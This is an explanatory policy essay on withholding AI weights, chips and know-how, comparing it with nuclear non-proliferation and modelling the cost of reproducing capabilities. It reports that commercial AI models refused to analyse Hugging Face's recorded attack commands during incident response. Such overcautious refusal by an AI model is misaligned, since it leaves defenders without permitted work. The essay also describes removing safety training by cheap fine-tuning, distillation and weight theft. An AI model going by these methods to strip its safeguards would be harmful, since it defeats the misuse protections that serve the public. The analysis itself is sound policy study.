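# Withholding AI models, chips and know-how to limit proliferation

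## What is held back, from whom, and how capability spreads anyway

Withholding, in AI policy, means keeping a model, computing power, data or know-how from some or all outsiders. Companies withhold their own products, as OpenAI did when it kept the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, from the public for most of 2019. Governments withhold goods that their firms make, as the United States does by limiting which advanced AI chips may go to China. The usual reason is to prevent misuse, since a model that can help maintainers find flaws in their software can also help intruders find them. Commercial advantage and military rivalry are often reasons to withhold too, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each reason counted.

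People disagree about whether withholding works. Supporters expect it to keep dangerous capabilities from those who would misuse them, or at least to give everyone else time to prepare. Critics reply that determined groups get the capability anyway, that withholding mostly deprives people who would have used it for protection, and that a refusal gives a rival a reason to build its own. These claims concern different actors and different periods, so several can be true at once.

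### Weights, access and computing power

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple calculating units. During training, software runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Anyone who has the finished file can run the model on their own machines and alter it.

Developers use computing power, or compute, to train a model, which produces its weights. Running the model each time somebody uses it takes more compute, called inference compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, the main stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Producing one answer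 takes far less compute than a training run, although models that work through long intermediate reasoning need more. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 39 countries that host public cloud data centres. Of these, 30 offer the graphics processors that AI needs, and some of those 30 have only chips suited to inference. A country may therefore be able to run a model that it could not have trained.

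Most leading commercial models stay on the developer's servers. Customers reach them through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's own software send requests and receive answers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says this lets a developer monitor use, limit its volume, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and shut the model down. *Geopolitical Considerations*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reports that OpenAI told the agency it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI said it could not have done so if the hackers had held the weights and run the models themselves. The agency also concluded from the episode that such hackers may use hosted models even when open ones are available to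 them.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer usually keeps the training data and code private, so specialists avoid the term "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models come with "no undo button". A website can delete the file, but nobody can delete all the copies people have already downloaded, and the developer has none of the controls just listed over them. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and skill to run and modify, so the added risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Several of these researchers work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models and has an interest in that conclusion.

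Safeguards keep a model from helping with harm. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they filter its inputs and outputs. A downloaded copy runs without the filters, and a little further training, called fine-tuning, can undo the refusals. The same is true of a hosted model's refusals if the developer lets customers fine-tune it. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than $0.20.

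### What can be withheld, and from whom

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), want to keep AI chips, the weights of potentially catastrophic models and the dangerous abilities of AI systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Restricting abilities is the subtlest of these measures because the model can stay on sale. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, mentions controls on who may use a model and for what, and filters on its outputs. Under trusted access, a developer can give vetted security teams an ability that it refuses to ordinary customers. It can also use staged release, publishing in steps with a review between them.

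Developers can also keep data and methods private. Publishing a model's weights reveals some of the method used to build it. NTIA reports that leading laboratories had already used the architecture and training process of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, to build models of similar ability. Developers can also keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by removing such material from its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as up to ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may weaken useful abilities.

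Capability also spreads through the news that something is possible. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. OpenAI had not released the model, but competitors now knew that the goal was achievable and could spend money on it with less fear of wasting it. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) says that the cost of reproducing a capability starts to fall when it is first demonstrated.

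A measure that restricts one group may not affect another. Chip controls on a rival state do nothing to stop a criminal at home, and an identity check on an API stops many criminals but not a state that can steal the model's weights. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* applies this point to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. A state may already have strong closed models, so one more open model adds little to its capabilities, while smaller groups depend more on what they can download.

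Withholding also affects people it was not meant to stop. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion into its own systems in July 2026. Commercial models behind APIs refused to process the recorded attack commands because their safeguards treated the material as offensive cyber activity. The company finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, and the case does not show how often such refusals occur.

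### Denial, delay, deterrence and inducement

The debate runs together four effects that need different evidence.

Denial means that others never get the capability, which requires an input that stays scarce. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes the partial success of nuclear non-proliferation to the scarcity of enriched uranium. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), doubts that anything similar will hold for AI. She distinguishes the frontier, the best model at a given time, from a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier grows more expensive each year, but the cost of reaching a fixed level drops fast once somebody has reached it. She thinks chip controls are useless against a person with eight processors in a basement but much more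 realistic as a way to limit who can build the giant clusters that frontier training needs. To support a claim of denial, one could point to an actor who wanted the capability, tried for years and still lacked it, and identify the input that stood in the way. The fact that nobody has displayed the capability is weak evidence, since some actors may not have tried and others may be keeping quiet.

Delay is how much later others get a capability than they would have if it had been released. Suppose a rival takes ten months to match a withheld model independently, but could have been running published weights within one. Withholding has delayed it by nine months. If a different company publishes equivalent weights after three months, and the rival has them running a month later, the delay shrinks to three months, though the developer's policy is the same. The gap between two models' release dates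 therefore doesn't measure what withholding achieved. Supporting a claim of delay requires the date of the match and some reason to think the actor would have used a release, such as a record of adopting other open models quickly. An article in Lawfare describes the value of delay as a head start in which defenders can find and patch flaws before attackers have the same tools, and counts the later arrival of useful models as the drawback.

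Deterrence occurs when the holder's reserve makes an attack or a rival programme not worth attempting. For example, an intruder might leave a bank alone on learning that its defenders have a stronger private model. This works only on people who know of the reserve, so a developer that conceals it gives up the effect. Other uses of the word have little to do with withholding. Commey applies it to default safeguards that discourage casual misusers, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply it to a standoff in which the threat of sabotage restrains states from racing for dominance in AI. Good evidence of deterrence would be documents or testimony from an attacker or rival who dropped a plan and named the reserve as the reason. An absence of attacks could equally well reflect a lack of interest.

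The opposite danger is that withholding a technology induces others to build their own. Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes demand towards smugglers, offshore providers and larger quantities of weaker chips. His examples include DeepSeek R1, a strong open-weight model that a Chinese company produced under US chip controls, and a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors. The controls did not prevent R1, but that does not show that they prompted it. The smugglers' customers found another way to get the same goods. Neither example establishes that restriction led anyone to build something they would not otherwise have built. Evidence for that would be a rise in spending, hiring or state support above the earlier trend, and documents that give the restriction as the motive. Conversely, NTIA suggests that foreign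 states and companies that can use open American models likely have less incentive to pay for their own, but it does not measure this effect.

### Five routes to a withheld capability

Others can reach a capability in several ways, and a restriction on one leaves the rest open.

- Independent training. The actor gathers chips, data and staff and trains its own model. This is the most expensive route, and it needs nothing from the holder except, perhaps, the knowledge that the goal is attainable.
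- Further training of an open model. Someone else has already paid for the costly first stage. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones by only several months, so the starting point is rarely far behind.
- Distillation. The actor trains a model on the outputs of a better one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. Outputs are enough, so the method works on closed models too, but it cannot by itself push beyond the state of the art.
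- Theft or leak. The actor obtains the weights themselves, and with them a model whose safeguards it can remove. The same report found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. It also warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and a thief who copies a file has every reason to keep quiet.
- Bought access. The actor uses the model through an intermediary or a false account. This gives it the use of the capability without the weights, for as long as the provider fails to notice.

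In Commey's simple model, each route yields an adequate substitute at some rate, and the average wait is one divided by the sum of the rates. A group with two routes, at invented rates of 0.5 and 0.3 a year, would wait an average of 1/0.8 years, or fifteen months. Closing the faster route would lengthen the wait to forty months, and closing only the slower one would lengthen it to twenty-four.

Withholding therefore delays only those who lack other routes to the capability. Where skilled attackers find substitutes faster than the hospitals and volunteer programmers who need protection, restriction leaves the attackers with better access. But Commey's model also includes opportunists who have almost no other route and would gain nearly the full capability from a public release, so Commey does not conclude that release is better. The model assumes that the routes are independent and their rates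 constant, which is false when one open release supplies everyone on the same day. Commey also lists the time sophisticated actors actually need as one of the quantities still unmeasured.

An actor has a latent capability if it could produce a dangerous capability at a known cost and delay but has not yet done so. In nuclear policy, the same idea describes states that could build a bomb but have stopped short. An AI example is Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 27 July 2026. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A ministry that uses such a cluster for weather forecasts has no hacking model, but its engineers could download K3, train away the refusals, and roughly estimate the cost and time beforehand. A small hospital could download the same weights but could not use them. Since no one can now keep K3 from the ministry, policy can only influence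 whether it takes the remaining steps. Toner also raises the possibility that a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would bring the ministry closer to a dangerous capability without any action on its part.

Five questions help to tell the effects apart in any one case:

1. What did the holder keep back, and from whom? A company may withhold weights from everyone and still sell the ability to most customers.
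2. How long did others take to match it? The answer depends on who the others are and on what counts as a match.
3. By what route did they get there? A match through independent training says little about the holder's security, and a match through distillation says a good deal about its control of access.
4. Did the withholding change their efforts? They may have worked harder because of it, given up, or carried on as before.
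5. What did people do with the time? Months in which nobody repaired or prepared anything protected the public only until they ran out.

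## Nuclear weapons: withheld know-how and latent capability

AI policy borrows many of its terms from nuclear policy, among them non-proliferation and latency. A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or uranium enriched in uranium-235. Plutonium forms in a reactor, and a chemical plant separates it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Producing either material takes large industrial plants, so a government that wants to keep others from getting the bomb can withhold the material, the machinery or the knowledge of how to build the plants. In 1946 the United States withheld the knowledge from Britain, its closest ally.

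### How the United States cut Britain off

In September 1941, Britain became the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* reports that British leaders thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later they could not find the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the Americans had become reluctant to let British scientists into the much larger Manhattan Project. Roosevelt and Churchill ended the standoff with the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, and British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb. In September 1944 the two leaders also agreed to continue full collaboration after the defeat of Japan, but Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this second agreement.

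In November 1945 President Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation". Little came of it, according to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by the State Department adviser Arneson. By April 1946 the British were complaining that they were not getting the information their programme needed. The American negotiators replied that the two governments would have to report any new arrangement to the United Nations, and that nothing should endanger the talks there on international control of atomic energy. Truman then told Attlee that the promise covered basic science but not the design or operation of atomic plants.

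The withholding therefore began before the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the law people usually blame for it. The bill, often called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it, originally offered some international exchange of scientific information. News of a Soviet spy network in Canada broke in February 1946, while the bill was before Congress, and legislators retitled its section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". Under the Act Truman signed in August, anyone who passed on "restricted data" could face the death penalty. The term covered data on weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material for power, and the Act made no exception for allies.

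Britain still had the knowledge its scientists were bringing home from the Manhattan Project. Under an arrangement of July 1946, it also received half of the newly available uranium ore, more than it could yet use, while the American programme ran short. In June 1946, as the bill went through Congress, British officials discussed a last appeal to Truman. According to Roitto (2015), *Dissenting Visions*, a dissertation drawn from government archives, they expected that if the appeal failed, the project would cost more and the plants would be delayed by six to eighteen months, but the work would go on. Few other cases of withholding offer an estimate of the delay made at the time by the people affected. It was a forecast, though, and nobody can check it against how the project would have gone if Britain had received the American designs.

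On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers secretly authorised research and development on atomic weapons. Britain exploded its first device on 3 October 1952, just over seven years after the first American test. The Soviet Union, America's rival, had tested one in August 1949, three years before Britain, an American ally. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos and then in the British programme, had passed material on the bomb to Soviet intelligence, and Brown thinks this explains much of the speed of the Soviet success. Fuchs had collected that material before the Act existed, so the Act came too late to keep it from him.

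### Did the cut-off cause the British bomb?

Britain decided to make plutonium before Congress passed the Act that shut it out, so the Act does not easily explain why Britain built its own bomb. Brown traces British contingency plans for producing plutonium to September 1945. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* show that Lord Halifax told the Americans the same year that Britain would set up its own establishment to research all aspects of atomic energy. According to the British Academy's *Chronology*, ministers authorised a reactor at Windscale to make plutonium on 18 December 1945. That was eight months before the Act and only a month after Truman had promised cooperation, so ministers wanted the plant even when they expected American help with it.

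The British programme also prompted some of the American withholding. Arneson writes that when Britain announced its plans for large plutonium reactors, American officials began to ask sharply whether they should share information that would help build such plants in a country so exposed in a future war.

However, Arneson gives the purpose of the plutonium reactor as research and eventual industrial or military use, so at the end of 1945 ministers had committed themselves only to a latent capability, not yet to a bomb. They formally decided to develop a weapon five months after the Act, and they plainly had the American position in mind. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly.

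The most quoted line in the story, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it," is also attributed to Bevin, but the minutes do not contain it. *The Nuclear Certificate*, an essay introducing the British Academy's collection of cabinet papers, traces it to the memory of Sir Michael Perrin, a scientific adviser who was present and repeated it to the BBC in 1982. The essay and the chronology place the remark in October 1946, when two economic ministers objected to spending £30–40 million on an enrichment plant. Brown places it at the January 1947 meeting, which those two ministers did not attend.

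Ministers also had other reasons for building a British bomb. *What's the Context?* (2022), by UK Government historians, mentions the Soviet threat, the absence of any defence pact (NATO was more than two years away), prestige, and the hope that nuclear research would help industry recover. It also notes that nobody in Parliament challenged Churchill when he said in November 1945 that he took it as already agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs. Roitto concludes that the bomb was the aim from the start, preferably with American cooperation but without it if necessary, and that the failure of cooperation then led to a domestic project.

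This evidence suggests that the cut-off reinforced a decision British leaders had largely made, and meant that they carried it out alone, at greater cost and somewhat later. Showing that withholding created the programme would require evidence of a minister who was content to rely on American weapons and changed his mind when the information stopped. Churchill comes closest, but he was willing to rely on American weapons even after the cut-off. When he returned to office in 1951, with the programme nearly complete, he argued that Britain "should have the art rather than the article", meaning the ability to make bombs without the bombs. He also expected to persuade Washington to hand over a reasonable share of the bombs it had made. His scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, talked him out of this plan. British leaders might have settled for the ability alone if American policy had been more generous,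 but Attlee and Bevin gave little sign of it.

The Americans did get something for their refusal. Under a new understanding reached in January 1948, Britain gave up the right, secured at Quebec, to be asked for its consent before the United States used the bomb, and the United States obtained most of the available uranium from then on. In return Britain received information in nine agreed areas, though less than it wanted. The exposure of Fuchs in 1950 ended any prospect of a joint weapons programme. In October 1957, shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower agreed to amend the Act, and Congress did so the following summer. By then Britain had tested an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb in the megaton range, so the law no longer denied it the capability. Brown attributes the amendment more to Sputnik and to the diplomacy of Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister,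 than to the British tests.

### Sharing civilian technology under inspection

By the 1950s the United States had begun to offer other countries civilian nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to use it for weapons. The offer was meant to give those countries less reason to start their own nuclear programmes, an idea that economists have since modelled as sharing to deter entry. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, extended a version of this exchange to all its members. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian plants, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy. Inspectors visit declared sites, read operating records, and install seals and cameras.

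In May 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the United States the heavy water, for peaceful purposes. The Indian government called the test a peaceful explosion. The main exporting countries responded to the test by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, require safeguards on a list of nuclear exports and ask suppliers to show particular restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. Each government applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licences.

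The suppliers' controls did not stop Pakistan, where A. Q. Khan built an enrichment programme on centrifuge designs he had taken from the Netherlands. He later sold the technology to others. Inspections also missed Iraq's large secret programme before 1991, because inspectors mostly looked at what states had declared. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how that failure led to the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers in states that accept it. The paper still credits the system with holding the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. That low number doesn't show how many states the controls stopped, since many never tried to build weapons and others relied on an ally's.

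Political scientists have tried to measure whether nuclear help makes weapons more likely. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive assistance", such as help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that even peaceful help made a country more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if it faced a security threat.

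If Fuhrmann is right, the treaty's central bargain partly undermines itself. His finding drew published objections within a year, and Kroenig's work emphasises sensitive help instead of ordinary civil cooperation. Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), disputes the link more broadly. He argues that a nuclear power programme adds technical ability but also makes a weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. In all such studies, a correlation between help and weapons may partly reflect existing intentions, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors. The evidence supports withholding enrichment and reprocessing more strongly than withholding nuclear technology in general.

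### Whether an unbuilt bomb deters or provokes

A state with a civilian enrichment plant can stay within the treaty and still be much closer to a bomb than its neighbours. Allison and Herzog, using Narang's terms, call it "hedging" when a government builds up this technical ability but puts off the decision to make a weapon. They contrast it with "hiding", a secret weapons programme, and "sprinting", an open race for the bomb. A government may move from one to another as its fear of detection changes. Hedging is attractive where detection is effective, because the facilities are legal and the government can truthfully say that it has no weapon.

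Latency is hard to measure because nobody can directly observe how fast a country without nuclear weapons could build one. As a proxy, *Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) lists every known enrichment and reprocessing facility in the world from 1939 to 2012, with its type and size, in a dataset of 253 entries. The list includes both industrial plants and small installations, such as an Algerian hot-cell facility, a shielded workplace for handling radioactive material. A study that counts every country on the list as latent will therefore treat some very different capabilities as equal.

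In an initial analysis of the data, Fuhrmann and Tkach found that states with such facilities were less often the targets of militarised disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force by another state. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Mehta and Whitlark were more doubtful that latency brings the advantages of an arsenal, and drew attention to its drawbacks. Fuhrmann's *Influence Without Arms* (2024) uses statistics and historical cases to show that latency can strengthen deterrence and increase a state's influence, but can also set off conflict and arms races.

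An unbuilt weapon can deter an attacker, who has to consider that the victim may respond by building the bomb and may use it later if the conflict lasts. The attacker may also be unsure whether the victim already has one. But these possibilities also give an enemy a reason to strike early, before there is a bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025. Japan, by contrast, has had enrichment and reprocessing plants for decades, and no one has attacked them.

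Japan also has an American alliance and a long record of accepting inspections, which shows the weakness of the statistical case for deterrence. Countries that can afford enrichment tend to be rich and well connected, which may explain their relative safety. Researchers can control for alliances and wealth, but the few latent states differ in many other ways. The evidence for provocation has a similar problem, since the states whose plants were bombed were already in bitter conflict with the attackers. It seems safest to conclude that latency has some deterrent value where others believe the state will stop short of a weapon, and that it invites attack or imitation where they do not.

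### Where the analogy with AI fails

Nuclear controls depend on the physical nature of fissile material. Allison and Herzog note that the last stage, assembling the weapon, can take place in a small laboratory and is difficult to observe. Enrichment and reprocessing are much harder to hide, because they release detectable emissions or need large buildings. Inspectors therefore watch the material to limit the number of possible bombs and to get early warning.

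A model's weights offer no such point of control, because anyone who holds the file can easily copy it. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with a plant's records, but they cannot count copies of a file on private disks. Fine-tuning an open-weight model for a harmful purpose is the AI counterpart of assembling the weapon. It needs no distinctive building and may take so little time that a warning would come too late.

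British officials expected the lack of American information to delay their programme by up to eighteen months, yet almost seven years passed between the approval of the Windscale reactor and the first test. Complete American blueprints would have shortened the programme, but Britain would still have had to build the plants and produce the plutonium. An AI model's weights already contain the result of the expensive stage, the training run, so a leak of weights may complete an AI programme in a day.

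Encryption software is a closer precedent in this respect. The US government once restricted its export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became part of ordinary commerce. This comparison is imperfect too, because encryption mostly protects its users, while the AI models at issue can help people attack others.

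The institute also argues that governments built the nuclear regime at enormous expense, through decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but did not have to rebuild it every few years. It warns that an AI regime that depended on the high cost of training might fail after a single discovery that made training cheap. The warning is fair, but the history of inspections suggests that the nuclear regime needed more repair than the institute implies. Governments had to revise it after India's test, after Iraq and after Khan.

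AI may make nuclear weapons harder to control by traditional means. Allison and Herzog worry that language models could replace some of the specialists a weapons programme needs, and they illustrate the danger with a simple model. It tracks P − D, where P is a proliferator's ability to evade detection and D is the ability of other states and inspectors to detect it. They assume that P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the difference is −30, which favours the detectors. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly later, because companies have commercial reasons to improve their models at science and engineering. D rises in steps, because governments have usually improved detection after a crisis. They do not offer the model as a forecast, but it shows that a lead in detection can disappear between two crises. Even if that happened, an AI system could not supply the plutonium,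 so controls on material would matter more than before.

Advanced chips are harder to control than fissile material but easier to control than model weights. Factories make them in countable numbers, they can't be copied like files, and a cluster large enough to train a leading model uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. But chips emit no radiation, have many harmless uses, and can be rented over a network from another country. Chip controls therefore most closely resemble nuclear supply controls when applied to the giant training clusters that Toner has in mind.

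The bargain of sharing under inspection applies better to hosted models than to downloaded ones, because a developer can cut off a hosted model but cannot take back published weights. Canada similarly could not take back the reactor it had supplied to India after India's nuclear test. Hosted access may not weaken other countries' wish for a model of their own, however. Britain continued its plutonium plans even while it held a signed American promise of cooperation, and a government that fears dependence on a foreign supplier may see access that the supplier can withdraw as a reason to build its own model.

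## Estimating what it costs others to reproduce a capability

The acquisition cost of a capability is the money, time and skill an actor needs to obtain it by the least demanding route. A government that wants its own model because it distrusts a foreign supplier has to estimate this cost and work out when it could afford it. The developer withholding the original needs the same figures to estimate how long withholding it will delay others.

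### A falling price and a growing number of buyers

In Sytsma's model, each actor weighs the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. The cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the capability worth acquiring. The authorities tolerate some access, perhaps by allied governments and vetted companies, but must restrain everyone else who wants it. As the cost falls, they have more actors to restrain, so controls can weaken even if the policy stays the same.

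A cruder version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that N = 1,000/C, where C is the current cost in millions of dollars and N is the number of actors willing to pay it. Ten actors would then be willing to pay $100 million each, a hundred would pay $10 million, and a thousand would pay $1 million. If the authorities tolerate access by M actors and spend e a year policing each of the others, their annual bill is e × (N − M). With M at ten and e at $1 million, they pay nothing while the capability costs $100 million. They pay $90 million a year once it costs $10 million, and $990 million a year once it costs $1 million. As the cost of the capability falls, the bill eventually exceeds their budget and the controls fail.

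In Sytsma's account, failure requires three conditions at once, and policy can influence two of them. In the cruder version, governments have little influence over general progress in chips and algorithms, but they can tolerate more users or find cheaper ways to police the rest. Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows. Unlike separate investigations of each suspect group, checks at a few large cloud providers might have this property, because a provider can screen a thousand customers with much the same system as a hundred.

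Export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost of acquiring a capability, and Sytsma expects them to change the decisions of actors who were only just willing to pay. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that a control doubles the cost from $10 million to $20 million and the number of buyers drops from a hundred to fifty. The fifty who remain value the capability most, and they may include the states and criminal groups that worried the authorities in the first place.

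### How long a given budget has to wait

Suppose a capability costs C to reproduce today and the cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C/gᵗ. An actor who will pay at most V can buy when the cost has fallen to V, which happens after

t = ln(C/V) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If C is $100 million and V is $1 million, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.61. With g at 3, ln(g) is about 1.10, so the actor waits roughly 4.2 years.

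A control that multiplies the cost by k adds ln(k)/ln(g) years to the wait, whatever C and V are. The table compares three rates of cost decline.

| Cost falls each year by a factor of | Wait from $100 million to $1 million | Delay from a control that doubles the cost | Cost increase needed for a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 7.6 months | 9-fold |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 4.6 months | 36-fold |
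| 16 | 1.7 years | 3 months | 256-fold |

Modest price increases therefore delay an actor by months, and the delay may be impossible to detect afterwards. Outsiders rarely know what a criminal group or a foreign ministry would pay, and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An error of that size moves the expected date by 2.1 years when g is 3, and by ten months when g is 16. Both are more than three times the delay from a control that doubles the cost, so if an actor acquires the capability a few months later than predicted, that is almost no evidence about whether the control worked.

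Slowing the decline in cost has a larger effect than raising the price once. If developers kept their methods private and g dropped from 6 to 3 for everyone else, the actor in the example would wait nineteen months longer. This secrecy is harder to maintain than a tariff or a licence, because it fails as soon as one well-informed laboratory publishes the methods.

The actor may also raise its budget in response to the control. If a state doubles its spending because a control has doubled the cost, C/V is unchanged and the control has not delayed that state. A budget that doubles every year has a larger effect. At g = 3, it shortens the wait from 4.2 years to 2.6, the same as if g were 6. A developer that withholds a model therefore has reason to watch its rivals' spending as closely as the price of training.

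### How fast training has become cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes the fall in training cost to hardware that performs more operations per dollar and algorithms that need fewer operations to reach the same result. It reports that the performance per dollar of graphics processors used in machine learning doubled about every two years, a factor of 1.4 a year. For image recognition, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of 2.5 a year. Multiplying the two factors gives a g of about 3.6.

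Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years, or 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2-fold a year, though Mosaic was describing its own product.

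An earlier study by Hernandez and Brown, which Pilz and colleagues cite, implies a slower decline. The computing needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier, fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019. Better algorithms alone therefore reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.7 a year. With the hardware trend added, the cost falls by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, the actor with $1 million waits just over five years for the $100 million capability, compared with three and a half years at a factor of 3.8.

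These figures come from 2022 or earlier and mostly concern image recognition, and Pilz and colleagues describe the analysis of other fields as limited. The figures also cover tasks that many researchers were competing to make cheaper. Someone who wants a model for attacking industrial control systems can use the general advances but may have to solve the specialised problems alone. On the other hand, the cost of reproducing recent language models may have fallen much faster than it did for image classifiers, in which case the lower rows of the table apply. Planning around a single value of g would be unwise.

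By contrast, the cost of building the newest model has risen. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether states can build their own advanced AI, cites cost modelling by the research organisation Epoch AI, which found that the cost of a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. The paper puts the cost of training programmes for the leading models of 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1–3 billion per model by late 2027. It concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model, though it will trail those its adversaries may have.

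Estimates also depend on what counts as a cost. Epoch AI's figures include the energy for the final run and a share of the hardware's price, based on how much of its useful life the run takes up, but leave out failed experiments and salaries. Under this method, a company that already owns a $1 billion cluster and uses it for a tenth of its life has spent $100 million on hardware. A newcomer that cannot rent the same chips has to spend the full $1 billion. If costs fall 3-fold a year, they take 2.1 years to fall by that factor of 10. At the top end, *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion and says it loses value quickly as better chips appear.

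### Cheaper training also helps the leader

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" is that an actor needs less money to reach a given level of performance, and the "performance effect" is that an actor spending the same amount as before gets a better model. In their notation, an investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) computing operations, which produce a model with performance p = f_a(b). Better hardware raises f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, for large and small investors alike.

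Suppose a leader spends $100 million on training, a follower spends $1 million, and training becomes three times as efficient each year for both. After two years, the follower's $1 million buys what $9 million would have bought at the start. If the leader has meanwhile tripled its spending each year, it spends $900 million, which buys what $8.1 billion would have bought. The follower is closer to matching the leader's original model, but the ratio of their spending has grown from 100 to 900. Reports that small groups are catching up and reports that the largest companies are pulling away can therefore both be accurate.

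Dangerous capabilities will therefore usually appear first at a few large companies, which will then have some time before others catch up. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the companies use this time to build defences with their stronger models, but doubt that this would work in every field. In biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a much better model gives little protection.

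A leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them now improves almost nothing. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling. If one model can already guide an amateur through every step of an attack, a model ten times better adds little for that amateur, and followers only need to match the first model. In direct contests, such as trading or hacking against active defenders, even a small lead may be decisive, so the leader's continued progress matters much more.

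### Cheaper routes and harder work

The formula estimates the cost of independent training, so it gives an upper limit for anyone with a cheaper route. A thief pays for the break-in, and that cost is unrelated to the cost of training. Copying a model through distillation can also be far cheaper than training from scratch, and RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. When a company publishes comparable weights, the cost of reproducing the capability falls within a day to the cost of running and adapting them.

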